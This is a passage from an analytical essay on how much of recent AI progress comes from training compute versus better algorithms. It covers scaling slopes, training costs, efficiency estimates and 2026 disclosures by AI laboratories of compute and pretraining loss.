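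The response may be weaker than this. Ho and colleagues found an average slope of 0.168 units per e-fold increase in compute on their original scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 were about 0.7 to 0.8 units apart on that scale, depending on the version of Claude. Counting that gap as 20 ECI points gives a slope of 4 to 5 points per e-fold, so one point would take 22 to 28 per cent more compute. Either way, the relation looks close to logarithmic over many orders of magnitude. Cunningham and colleagues caution that little data exists on training compute for models released since 2024.

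### The price of the next step

Laboratories rarely publish the cost of training a single frontier model, so current figures are rough. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went into final training runs. If the same share of Anthropic's $9.7 billion R&D computing bill for the first half of 2026 went into final runs, the company spent a little under $1 billion on them across all its models.

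Estimating the cost from the number of operations gives a lower figure. An Nvidia H100 performs up to about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training. At 40 per cent of that speed, 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours, which costs roughly $200 million at an assumed $3 an hour.

An unusually large run could cost more than either figure. A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If the up-front cost is spread over six years, using the whole site for three months costs about $1.8 billion, before interest.

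If a frontier run costs roughly $500 million and methods stay fixed, gaining one more ECI point would add $80 million to $140 million to the cost. Doubling the time horizon would bring the total to $2.3 billion, and quadrupling it would bring the total to $10.6 billion.

Better methods greatly reduce these prices. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency has grown about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, and at 6.5 ECI points per e-fold, a training run of the same size would score about eight points higher each year. Chips also provide 30 per cent more computing per dollar each year. With both gains, a model with twice today's horizon would cost about $500 million to train next year, the same as today's model.

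But the horizon has grown faster than that, doubling about every seven months. The next table shows what a run would cost if that pace continued, with chips improving by 30 per cent a year in both columns.

| Time from now | Cost with methods frozen | Cost with methods improving 3.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $5.3 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 2 years | $56 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 3 years | $585 billion | $14 billion |

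On these assumptions, money alone could not have sustained the recent pace for long. The right-hand column implies that training compute grows about fourfold a year, close to its actual growth. But this agreement does not confirm the estimates, because Whitfill and colleagues derived the 3.5-fold figure from the same elasticity and past growth in compute.

The right-hand column also leaves out the cost of finding better methods, which is larger than the cost of the final runs. In Ho and colleagues' data, the frontier's average pace converts to roughly 13 to 16 ECI points a year. If Anthropic's models improved at that rate in the first half of 2026, the company spent $1.2–1.5 billion on R&D computing for each point. That is about ten times the cost of gaining a point through a larger run that uses the same methods.

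The lower price shows what a laboratory loses by making its next run slightly smaller. A model trained in a run 30 per cent smaller would score about two points lower, which equals roughly two months of progress at the average pace. The higher price is an average over all research, including experiments that fail or that will only help later models. It does not show how many points a laboratory would lose if it cut its research budget, partly because laboratories learn from one another's discoveries.

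### Cheaper old capabilities and dearer new ones

Reports that AI is rapidly becoming cheaper seem to conflict with these rising bills. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost of a given score fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

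The rate at which costs fall varies with the benchmark and with the time since a model first reached a given score. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in games. They fell at a rate of 75-fold a year just after a model first reached a score, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work with a similar spread, in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another.

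These figures are prices for running a model at a performance level that some model has already reached. They exclude the cost of training and partly reflect changes in profit margins. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competitors catch up. The 13-fold fall in price is therefore not an estimate of algorithmic efficiency, and using it as one would make training compute look less important than it is.

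Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI. Laboratories are paying more to build each new model, even as last year's best model becomes much cheaper for customers. If investors withdrew, the price of existing capabilities could keep falling for some time as developers found cheaper ways to deliver them, even while the next frontier model was delayed.

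### Returns to reinforcement learning and inference

The scaling laws cover pretraining, but much of the recent progress has come from two other uses of compute. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. At inference, a model can reason at length before it answers, which takes more compute per question. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* treats both inference compute and training compute as basic drivers of progress.

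Reinforcement learning still has no widely accepted public counterpart to Hoffmann's formula. Cunningham and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that its scaling laws "remain largely unpublished". The available evidence comes from comparing models. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4o, which answers without extended reasoning, scores 1.77, while OpenAI's early reasoning model o1 scores 2.28 at its high setting. The gap equals almost a year of frontier progress at the average pace. At Ho and colleagues' average slope, closing it with a larger training run of the older kind would take about 21 times the compute.

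This comparison measures the combined gain from reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and any other changes between the two models. It doesn't show how much compute the new training took, or the gain from ten times as much, which is the figure needed for a budget calculation.

Ho and colleagues found that frontier progress roughly doubled in speed in the spring of 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Every model that raised the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, but the acceleration began several months before such models became common, so the timing is uncertain evidence of what reinforcement learning contributed. Lewis suspects that some of the acceleration comes from the tests. Many new benchmarks focused on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and they separated strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks did. Lewis admits that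 the evidence for this explanation is far from conclusive. If the explanation is right, the returns to reinforcement learning are smaller than the scores suggest.

Cunningham and colleagues' reading of work from 2023 implies that raising a model's capability by one ECI point is as useful for research as 16 to 35 per cent more inference compute. If each e-fold increase in training compute adds 6.5 points, a tenfold larger training run would be as useful as 9 to 90 times as much inference compute. This estimate is rough, and it combines two studies that used different tasks and generations of models.

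A laboratory also pays for training compute once, but for inference compute every time someone uses the model. Using ten times the compute for every answer would have added almost $22 billion to Anthropic's $2.4 billion bill for serving customers in the first half of 2026, while making a $500 million training run ten times larger would add $4.5 billion. For a few difficult research problems, though, buying more inference is much cheaper than training a larger model.

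Developers no longer aim only for the lowest loss from a given training budget, because they also have to keep paying for inference. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they train small models on far more text than Hoffmann's rule recommends, because small models are cheap to run. Under the corrected formula, a model half the optimal size for 10^24 FLOP can reach the same loss with about 26 per cent more training compute, and it needs about half as much compute to process each token. Measuring only loss would miss this saving in inference compute.

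Epoch AI estimates that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity, measured in operations, grew 2.6-fold. A laboratory may therefore gain more from running agents on a fixed number of new chips than it would expect from past chip generations.

### Whether returns diminish depends on the scale

Suppose a model scores 150 on the ECI and has a time horizon of one hour. With methods frozen, the estimates of 6.5 points per e-fold and an elasticity of 0.454 imply the following:

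| Training compute | ECI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 times today's | 150 | 1 hour |
| 10 times | 165 | 2.8 hours |
| 100 times | 180 | 8.1 hours |
| 1,000 times | 195 | 23 hours |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds the same 15 points to the ECI, and almost three times as many hours to the time horizon as the previous increase did. Both measures still grow more slowly than compute, so each further dollar buys less. Returns could increase, however, if measured by economic value. If a model's value rose with the cube of its time horizon, ten times the compute would make it 23 times as valuable. Value would grow faster than compute with any exponent above about 2.2.

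Lewis's objection that capability scales lack equal units applies to both measures. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If minutes measured capability directly, that one upgrade would have been a bigger advance than all previous AI progress. Lewis suggests that time horizons grow exponentially partly because the time people need rises exponentially as tasks get harder for them. The ECI gives more plausible intervals, but they depend on the S-shaped curve used to convert scores into estimates of capability. Epoch AI chose that curve by convention, and other curves can fit the data equally well.

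This is a strong objection to any general claim that returns diminish, but it weakens estimates of delay much less, because changing the scale does not change the compute needed to reach a milestone. The choice of scale matters again when a forecast goes beyond the data, because a relation that is straight on one scale is curved on another, and forecasters have to decide which line to extend. Small differences in elasticity then produce large differences in the compute required. Going from a two-hour horizon to one of a working month, about 167 hours, takes roughly 17,000 times the effective compute at an elasticity of 0.454 and 64,000 times at 0.40. The Llama and Qwen models cover only about four orders of magnitude of training compute, and their slight flattening at the top is consistent with either elasticity.

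## Estimating how much of past progress came from compute

The Llama and Qwen comparisons show the effect of extra compute when the training recipe stays the same. But developers kept changing the recipe as they trained larger models. To explain past progress, researchers therefore have to separate the effect of more compute from the effect of better methods, and they usually do this in one of two ways.

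### Counting what compute does not explain

One approach starts from a measured slope, such as the rise in capability for each e-fold increase in compute. Researchers use the slope to calculate how much the growth in compute should have raised capability, and they attribute the rest of the observed rise to better methods. Economists estimate productivity growth in much the same way, as the growth in output that remains after accounting for extra labour and machinery.

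Suppose the best model scores 1.60 one year on the original scale behind the ECI, and the next year's best model scores 2.10 with four times the compute. At the average slope of 0.168 units per e-fold increase in compute, the extra compute explains 0.168 × ln 4 ≈ 0.233 units of the 0.50-unit rise. The other 0.267 units equal the gain from multiplying compute by e^(0.267/0.168) ≈ 4.9, so algorithmic efficiency has grown about 4.9-fold.

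The estimate is very sensitive to the slope. The same two models imply a threefold gain in efficiency with LLaMA 2's slope of about 0.20, but a sixteenfold gain with Llama 3.1's slope of about 0.12. A lower slope raises the estimate because it leaves more of the rise unexplained and also converts each unexplained unit into a larger multiple of compute.

The part of past progress that compute doesn't explain reflects better algorithms and training data, but also errors in the compute estimates and any gains from training models for a particular benchmark.

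### Dividing the credit with a regression

The other procedure fits a single regression with compute, release date and sometimes the developer as inputs. These inputs are correlated, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so researchers need a rule for dividing the credit. Many use a Shapley decomposition, which adds the inputs to the regression in every possible order and averages what each one contributes.

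For example, suppose compute alone explains 60 per cent of the variation in models' scores, release date alone explains 50 per cent, and the two together explain 70 per cent.

| Order | Added by compute | Added by release date |
|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 60 | 10 |
| Release date first | 20 | 50 |
| Average | 40 | 30 |

Compute gets 40 percentage points of the variation, release date gets 30, and the remaining 30 are unexplained. The averages for compute and release date always add up to the total that the regression explains, but splitting the overlap this way is a convention and cannot identify which input caused the shared part.

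The shares also depend on which models are in the sample. If every model had used the same amount of compute, compute would explain none of the differences between them, however strongly it affects performance.

In an early use of the method, Epoch AI attributed about 45 per cent of progress in image recognition to compute, 45 per cent to algorithms and 10 per cent to larger datasets.

### From threefold to tenfold a year

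Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, produced the estimate that later work usually starts from. They analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known results on standard collections of Wikipedia and newspaper text. They took Hoffmann's scaling formula, dropped the floor because their data could not pin it down, and let both remaining terms shrink over time:

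L = (A/N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, Y is the date of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. The constants a and b measure how quickly better methods reduce each part of the loss. The researchers compared about 90 versions of the formula and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months. This means compute efficiency rises about 2.7-fold a year, usually rounded to threefold. The 95 per cent interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to gains of between 1.8-fold and 6.3-fold a year.

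The 22,000-fold gain mentioned earlier comes from their figures, which also show compute growing about a million-fold from 2014 to 2023. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 58 per cent of the growth in effective compute. Their Shapley decomposition attributes more to compute, between 60 and 95 per cent depending on which two models they compare. For instance, larger models and more text account for 81 per cent of the improvement between a simple neural network of 2012 and GPT-3. The percentages differ partly because the Shapley figures divide the improvement in prediction, measured on an ordinary scale, while the 58 per cent divides growth in effective compute on a logarithmic one.

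No comparison in the data directly shows a gain anywhere near 22,000-fold. The formula also assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could badly distort the result, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate. For example, if the laboratories with the best methods also train the largest models, the regression will attribute some of the benefit of those methods to compute.

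The *Rosetta Stone* paper of December 2025 avoids part of this problem by using the slopes within the Llama generations. Ho, Denain and colleagues credit better methods with a gain of about 0.3 units a year. At the average slope, achieving that gain through compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6 times as much compute each year. The rest of the frontier's annual rise corresponds to compute growing about 4.5-fold a year, in line with direct estimates of its growth. That agreement is encouraging, but the sixfold figure depends heavily on how they calculated it.

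| Method | Annual gain in efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Slope within three Llama generations | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Same slope, following the most efficient models instead of the most capable | 9-fold | 3 to 40 |
| Slope across all models with compute estimates | 2.7-fold | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| Compute and release date in one regression | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
| Direct comparison of models with similar scores | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |

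The 2.7-fold figure is probably too low. Larger models tend to be newer, so a slope fitted to all of them includes some of the benefit of better methods.

Anson Ho, who led both papers, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in 2026. Ho's best guess was tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. This is higher than the earlier figures partly because they largely miss improvements made after pretraining, such as training models to reason at length. Reasoning training alone may have improved scores on some science and mathematics benchmarks by as much as using about ten times the compute would have.

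Ho treats the tenfold figure as a rough judgement and gives several reasons for doubt. With updated data, the interval around the 2024 estimate widened to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold. The open model gpt-oss-20b used as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and comparing the two implies a gain of only 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) also finds that published estimates differ by an order of magnitude. It pools four of them into a gain of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. The pooled figure gives most weight to how cheaply developers can run a model of fixed ability, which can improve at a different rate from training efficiency.

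### Catching up and advancing the frontier

The highest estimates measure catch-up progress, which is how fast the training compute needed for a capability falls after a model first reaches it. Frontier efficiency is the improvement that better methods bring to the best model a given amount of compute can produce. Catch-up progress is easier to observe, but frontier efficiency matters more for when a new capability arrives.

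Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 and an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores on the index, Scher identified the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and nearly 60-fold on a weighted average. After considering other evidence, Scher estimated a 20-fold fall per year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

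A critic objected that the result depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers may have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for weaker methods. If so, almost any later model with similar scores would look like a great advance. When Scher repeated the calculation without the two models, the average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, but the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic then withdrew the claim that the two models were the main cause of the result.

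The underlying problem remains, because individual trend lines imply efficiency gains ranging from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. The steepest begins with Grok 3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached a similar score about a week later with far less estimated compute. Methods did not improve that much in a week. In a more extreme example from Ho, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 with a fifth of the compute a month after Grok 4's release. At that pace, efficiency would improve 5^12-fold, or about 244 million-fold, in a year.

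The choice of threshold also matters. Epoch AI found in its image-recognition study that this choice could change the estimated pace of progress about tenfold. An old model needs only a little extra compute to pass an easy threshold, so better methods seem unimportant. It might need an implausibly large amount to pass a hard one, which makes better methods seem responsible for nearly all the progress.

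Even a perfect estimate of catch-up would probably exceed frontier efficiency, because developers can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of its training compute, according to Epoch AI. Distillation saves a great deal of compute, but only once a strong model exists. Estimates of catch-up usually leave out the compute that went into the larger model.

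### A study of 809 models

A study from MIT gives compute much more of the credit, at least at the frontier. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and corrected the scores for guessing. Their regression is

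ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder,

where y is a model's corrected score. The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer. Ten times the compute multiplies the odds by e^0.789 ≈ 2.2, which would raise a score of 50 per cent to 69 per cent.

The period term captures improvements that all developers share. It rose by 0.692 between the earliest period, which ended in September 2023, and the latest, which began in July 2024. That rise had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.692/0.789) ≈ 7.5. The midpoints of the two periods are about 19 months apart, so shared methods improved about 3.5-fold a year, near the lower end of the other estimates.

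The developer term measures each company's lasting advantage, the "secret sauce" of the title. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently, and Microsoft used it about 60 times as efficiently. The remainder, which covers everything specific to one model, is also large. Within a single company, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times more compute to match one at the 90th percentile.

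Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of frontier performance to compute, but the share is smaller for differences in performance across all 809 models in the same regression. A Shapley decomposition attributes 32 per cent of those differences to compute, 14 per cent to developers' own methods, about 7 per cent to shared progress and the other 47 per cent to factors specific to individual models. For the best model of each period, they divided the predicted performance among the regression's terms, and compute's share rose from 77 per cent for Llama 2 70B to 88 per cent for GPT-4.5.

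They also divided the improvement between those two models, measured in log-odds:

| Contribution | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 |
| Model-specific effects | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

The parts do not sum exactly to the total because of rounding. Compute accounts for more than the whole improvement because GPT-4.5 scored lower than the regression predicts for an OpenAI model that large.

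These results depend on an estimated 5,000-fold difference in compute between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. The models came out about 19 months apart, which implies growth of around 200-fold a year. Direct estimates of the growth in frontier training compute are much lower, at four- to fivefold a year. Part of the discrepancy arises because the comparison starts with Llama 2 70B, the best early model in the sample, although the larger and stronger GPT-4 had come out a few months before it. The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is also an outside estimate, from the website LifeArchitect.ai, because OpenAI has not published the model's size.

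When Mertens and colleagues removed all the estimates from that website, the best late model became DeepSeek V3, with only about 80 times the compute of Llama 2 70B. Compute then accounted for 1.5 of a rise of about 1.8 in log-odds, or roughly 80 per cent. Their main conclusion still holds, but the test compares an early model that was not the largest of its time with a much larger late one. If compute had grown 4.5-fold a year over the same period, it would have risen about elevenfold. With a 7.5-fold gain from shared methods, compute would then account for about 55 per cent of the growth in effective compute. Most of the apparent conflict between this study and the others therefore comes from the compute figures for particular models and the choice of which quantity to divide into shares.

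The estimate of shared progress varies widely with the set of models used. Mertens and colleagues also ran the regression on smaller groups of models. Converted the same way, their results give a 2.2-fold gain for the 122 models from major developers, which is statistically indistinguishable from no gain, and a gain of about 51-fold for the larger half of those models. The slope on compute in that half is only 0.467, so the same change in scores converts into a much bigger multiple of compute. Even with that slope, compute would explain about two-thirds of the improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5.

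### Why methods matter more below the frontier

Below the frontier, the same study finds large gains from better methods. Google's Flan UL2 passed a corrected score of 15 per cent early in the sample. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later did slightly better with a fiftieth of the compute. Shared progress and developers' own methods contributed about equally to this reduction. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, the compute needed fell by a factor of nearly 8,000.

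This fits the frontier result because the two comparisons select different models. To find the cheapest way of reaching an old score, a researcher looks for exceptionally efficient models and holds the score almost constant. Compute falls, so all the progress must be attributed to methods. To find the frontier, the researcher picks the highest score regardless of cost, which favours models that use exceptional amounts of compute. Small models are also cheaper to experiment with, and their developers can distil larger models.

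Mertens and colleagues conclude that developers without superior access to compute are likely to fall behind at the frontier. Their evidence has limits beyond the compute estimates. Many of the 809 models are modified versions of one another. The 770 models on the leaderboard that supplied most of the data are built on only 211 base models. MMLU-Pro mainly tests knowledge and reasoning in exam questions, so it is weak evidence of performance on long software tasks. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, shared methods had the same effect as an elevenfold increase in compute, instead of 7.5-fold, and compute's share of frontier performance was 73 per cent instead of 75.

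The study also excludes ten reasoning models because it has no data on the compute they use while answering. When they are included, frontier progress appears to depend less on compute, although compute remains the largest factor. Reasoning models have led the frontier since late 2024, so the 88 per cent figure describes earlier progress better than current progress.

### Compute's share at each rate of progress

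If frontier training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and better methods multiply efficiency by g, compute's share of the growth in effective compute is

ln 4.5 / (ln 4.5 + ln g).

The three main estimates give the following shares. The range for the threefold estimate is the wider one from Ho's review.

| Annual gain from better methods | Compute's share | Range of the gain | Compute's share across that range |
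|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 58% | 1.5 to 64 | 27–79% |
| 6-fold | 46% | 1 to 50 | 28–100% |
| 10-fold | 40% | 2 to 50 | 28–68% |

The central estimates differ by less than 20 percentage points because the formula uses the logarithm of g, which shrinks large differences. Using the 60-fold catch-up figure would reduce compute's share to 27 per cent, but it would combine compute growth at the frontier with efficiency gains at lower levels.

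Other published figures fall within the same range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts annual growth in training compute at about fivefold and annual efficiency gains at between twofold and sixfold, which implies that compute accounts for 47 to 70 per cent of progress. Tadepalli uses an estimate from Whitfill and colleagues that better methods account for 46 per cent of the growth in time horizons, with a range of 31 to 71 per cent, which leaves 54 per cent for compute.

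All these shares assume that training compute has kept growing at its long-run rate, but data since 2024 are too scarce to confirm this. If compute now only doubles each year while methods improve sixfold, compute's share is 28 per cent. Fairly small errors in estimates of recent training runs can therefore change the answer as much as assuming a tenfold rather than a threefold gain from methods. Compute probably supplied about half of the growth in effective compute, with plausible values from about 30 to 70 per cent.

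### From a share to the effect of a cut

If a laboratory's training compute halved once and then grew as before, while methods kept improving at their old rate, its progress would be delayed by about two to three months, but compute's contribution to progress would not be halved. The delay in years is ln 2 divided by the annual growth in the logarithm of effective compute. It is 3.2 months if methods improve threefold a year, 2.5 months if sixfold and 2.2 months if tenfold. Compute's share of progress falls from 58 to 40 per cent across these cases, but the delay changes by only a month.

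A bigger difficulty is that compute's share of past progress does not determine how much progress would slow if compute stopped growing, because the freeze could also change how fast methods improve. Under the sixfold estimate, if training compute stopped growing for a year and methods still improved sixfold, growth in effective compute that year would fall by 46 per cent on a logarithmic scale, which is compute's historical share. But laboratories might also have fewer chips for testing ideas. If methods then improved only 2.4-fold, half the usual rate on a logarithmic scale, growth would fall by 73 per cent. If researchers instead responded to the shortage by finding savings they had previously ignored, and methods improved tenfold, growth would fall by only 30 per cent.

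Past data cannot settle which case is most likely. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that estimates may credit software with gains that growing compute drove or made possible. As Epoch AI notes, the record does not show what would have happened if OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with ten times the compute and the methods of the time. It also does not show which methods OpenAI would have found with a tenth of the chips.

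## Checking the estimates against what laboratories disclose

Compute's share of recent progress is uncertain partly because outsiders have had to guess how much compute went into each leading model. Anthropic narrowed the range on 4 December 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) states that most of the Claude models the company released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the leader of the 2020 study of scaling laws, also wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, though he still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

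Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, said the same day that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude, and that some models used far less than 10^26 FLOP. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports his argument that compute is a poorer guide to frontier progress than people expect, because many recent gains came from better algorithms. The totals include reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. But the disclosure covers only "most" models, and a year's releases include small and medium-sized ones, so Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26 FLOP.

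Anthropic benefits from this account in some ways. McCandlish believes that the company trains more efficiently than its competitors, which should appeal to investors, and Kaplan used the figures to argue that compute alone is a poor basis for limits on AI development. The disclosure also has drawbacks for Anthropic. It helps competitors, and it supports Anthropic's proposal to lower the legal threshold for large developers' models to 10^25 FLOP, a change that McCandlish thinks may affect Anthropic more than most companies.

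### Smaller training runs than outsiders assumed

Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the sizes of unpublished models on LessWrong, had guessed that training the Claude Opus 4 series took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. That figure corresponds to 650 billion active parameters (those used for each token) and 120 training tokens per active parameter (6 × 650 billion × 78 trillion ≈ 3 × 10^26). In a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Nesov lowered the guess to about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, a quarter of the earlier total.

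The error in estimated spending is smaller. Nesov had assumed that Anthropic used a low-precision number format, in which chips usually perform twice as many operations per second, but now thinks it used a slower format. The hardware estimate therefore only halved, from the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s to 25,000.

Outside guesses were also too high in early 2025. Anthropic contacted a writer to say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (Willison 2025). At $3 per chip-hour, $30 million buys roughly 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If Anthropic's training runs had grown 4.5-fold a year from that size, they would have passed 10^26 around the middle of 2026. Runs that were smaller than expected may therefore have grown at the usual rate from a lower starting point, although Sonnet is a medium-sized model and the 2026 releases vary in size.

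This matters because an error of the same proportion for every model does not affect compute's share of progress. If outsiders had overestimated every Claude model fourfold, compute would still have grown as fast as they thought. If they had been right about the early models and overestimated only the latest one fourfold, compute would have grown 2.8-fold a year over three years, rather than the 4.5-fold they estimated. For the same rise in capability, the gain from better methods would then have to be 9.5-fold a year instead of sixfold, and compute's share of the growth in effective compute would fall from 46 to 32 per cent. Anthropic's figures do not show which case is closer to the truth.

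They also don't show that future runs will stay small. Kaplan thinks a developer might remain at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in any one run, as AI makes research more productive, but Nesov expects Anthropic's next large run, which the company has postponed, to use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

### Loss and capability

Kaplan's post replied to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed that laboratories use pretraining loss to set common limits on AI development. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, acknowledging that they would help competitors, and Kaplan then published Anthropic's.

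OpenAI reports a loss of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic reports 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, but these figures don't show which model predicts text better. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that only the shapes of the curves are comparable, because each laboratory uses its own test data and its own units. OpenAI's data come from its own software, and some kinds of text are easier to predict than others. Laboratories also divide text into tokens differently, and longer tokens give a higher loss per token even if the model is just as good.

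The next table compares loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI. The figures come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of Kaplan's post by the Chinese technology site 机器之心.

| Model | Loss on its developer's scale | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
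| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The three Sonnet models have nearly the same loss, but their scores rose by 10.5 points in eight months, which is about the frontier's average pace. At 6.5 points per e-fold of compute, a larger run of the same kind would need about five times the compute to produce that gain. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. OpenAI built GPT-4.5 as a larger pretrained model, whereas o3 gained most of its advantage from reinforcement learning and reasoning at length before it answers.

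Low loss still matters. Anthropic's internal models also gained 10.5 points between August and November 2026, while their loss fell by 0.013. The same gain in capability has therefore come both with and without a better pretrained model.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis of 13 OpenAI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) find that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. According to 机器之心, the ECI did not accelerate as much. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year between Claude 1 in March 2023 and Mythos Preview in April 2026, and then about twice as fast, by about 0.043 a year, up to the November internal model. This was a much smaller acceleration than OpenAI's.

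Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later training and the move to reasoning models. Pretraining methods may still have improved over that period. If GPT-5.2 reached the same loss with a tenth of GPT-4's compute, for example, pretraining would have become ten times as efficient. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP, which would show whether this happened.

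Measurement problems may also have affected the curve. GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and the published losses may not correct for this. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz considers possible but unlikely. The change in tokens would not explain why GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly the same loss but very different scores.

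### Google DeepMind's explanation

Google DeepMind gives more of the credit to compute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the company's long-run trend, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) attributes this to more compute and organisational investment. The company found no significant overall acceleration of its AI research and development, and its internal measure of capability had been rising at a steady rate.

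This is compatible with Kaplan's account, because Google was explaining why one model rose above a trend, while Kaplan was explaining growth over several years. Suppose better methods produced most of the trend, and Google then trained a model with twice the compute the trend implied. At 6.5 points per e-fold of compute, the model would score 4.5 points above trend, and Google could correctly credit compute for the difference. Measuring the effect of compute this way would also require separating it from the effect of the organisational investment made at the same time.

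Google has its own reasons to emphasise compute. It is spending about $200 billion on AI data centres and equipment in 2026. 鲍 reports in *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注* that Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, said in August that revenue did not yet justify the industry's capital spending and that the main reason to invest was the prospect of AI that improves itself. But in a safety report, Google has an incentive to play down how much AI already improves itself.

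### Heavy spending without the best models

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI probably had the most compute of any AI developers at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI says they were "not necessarily the leaders in model quality". Meta owned the equivalent of about 2.3 million H100s, compared with the 1.7 million that OpenAI rented, but in May 2026 it was still trying to catch up in model quality.

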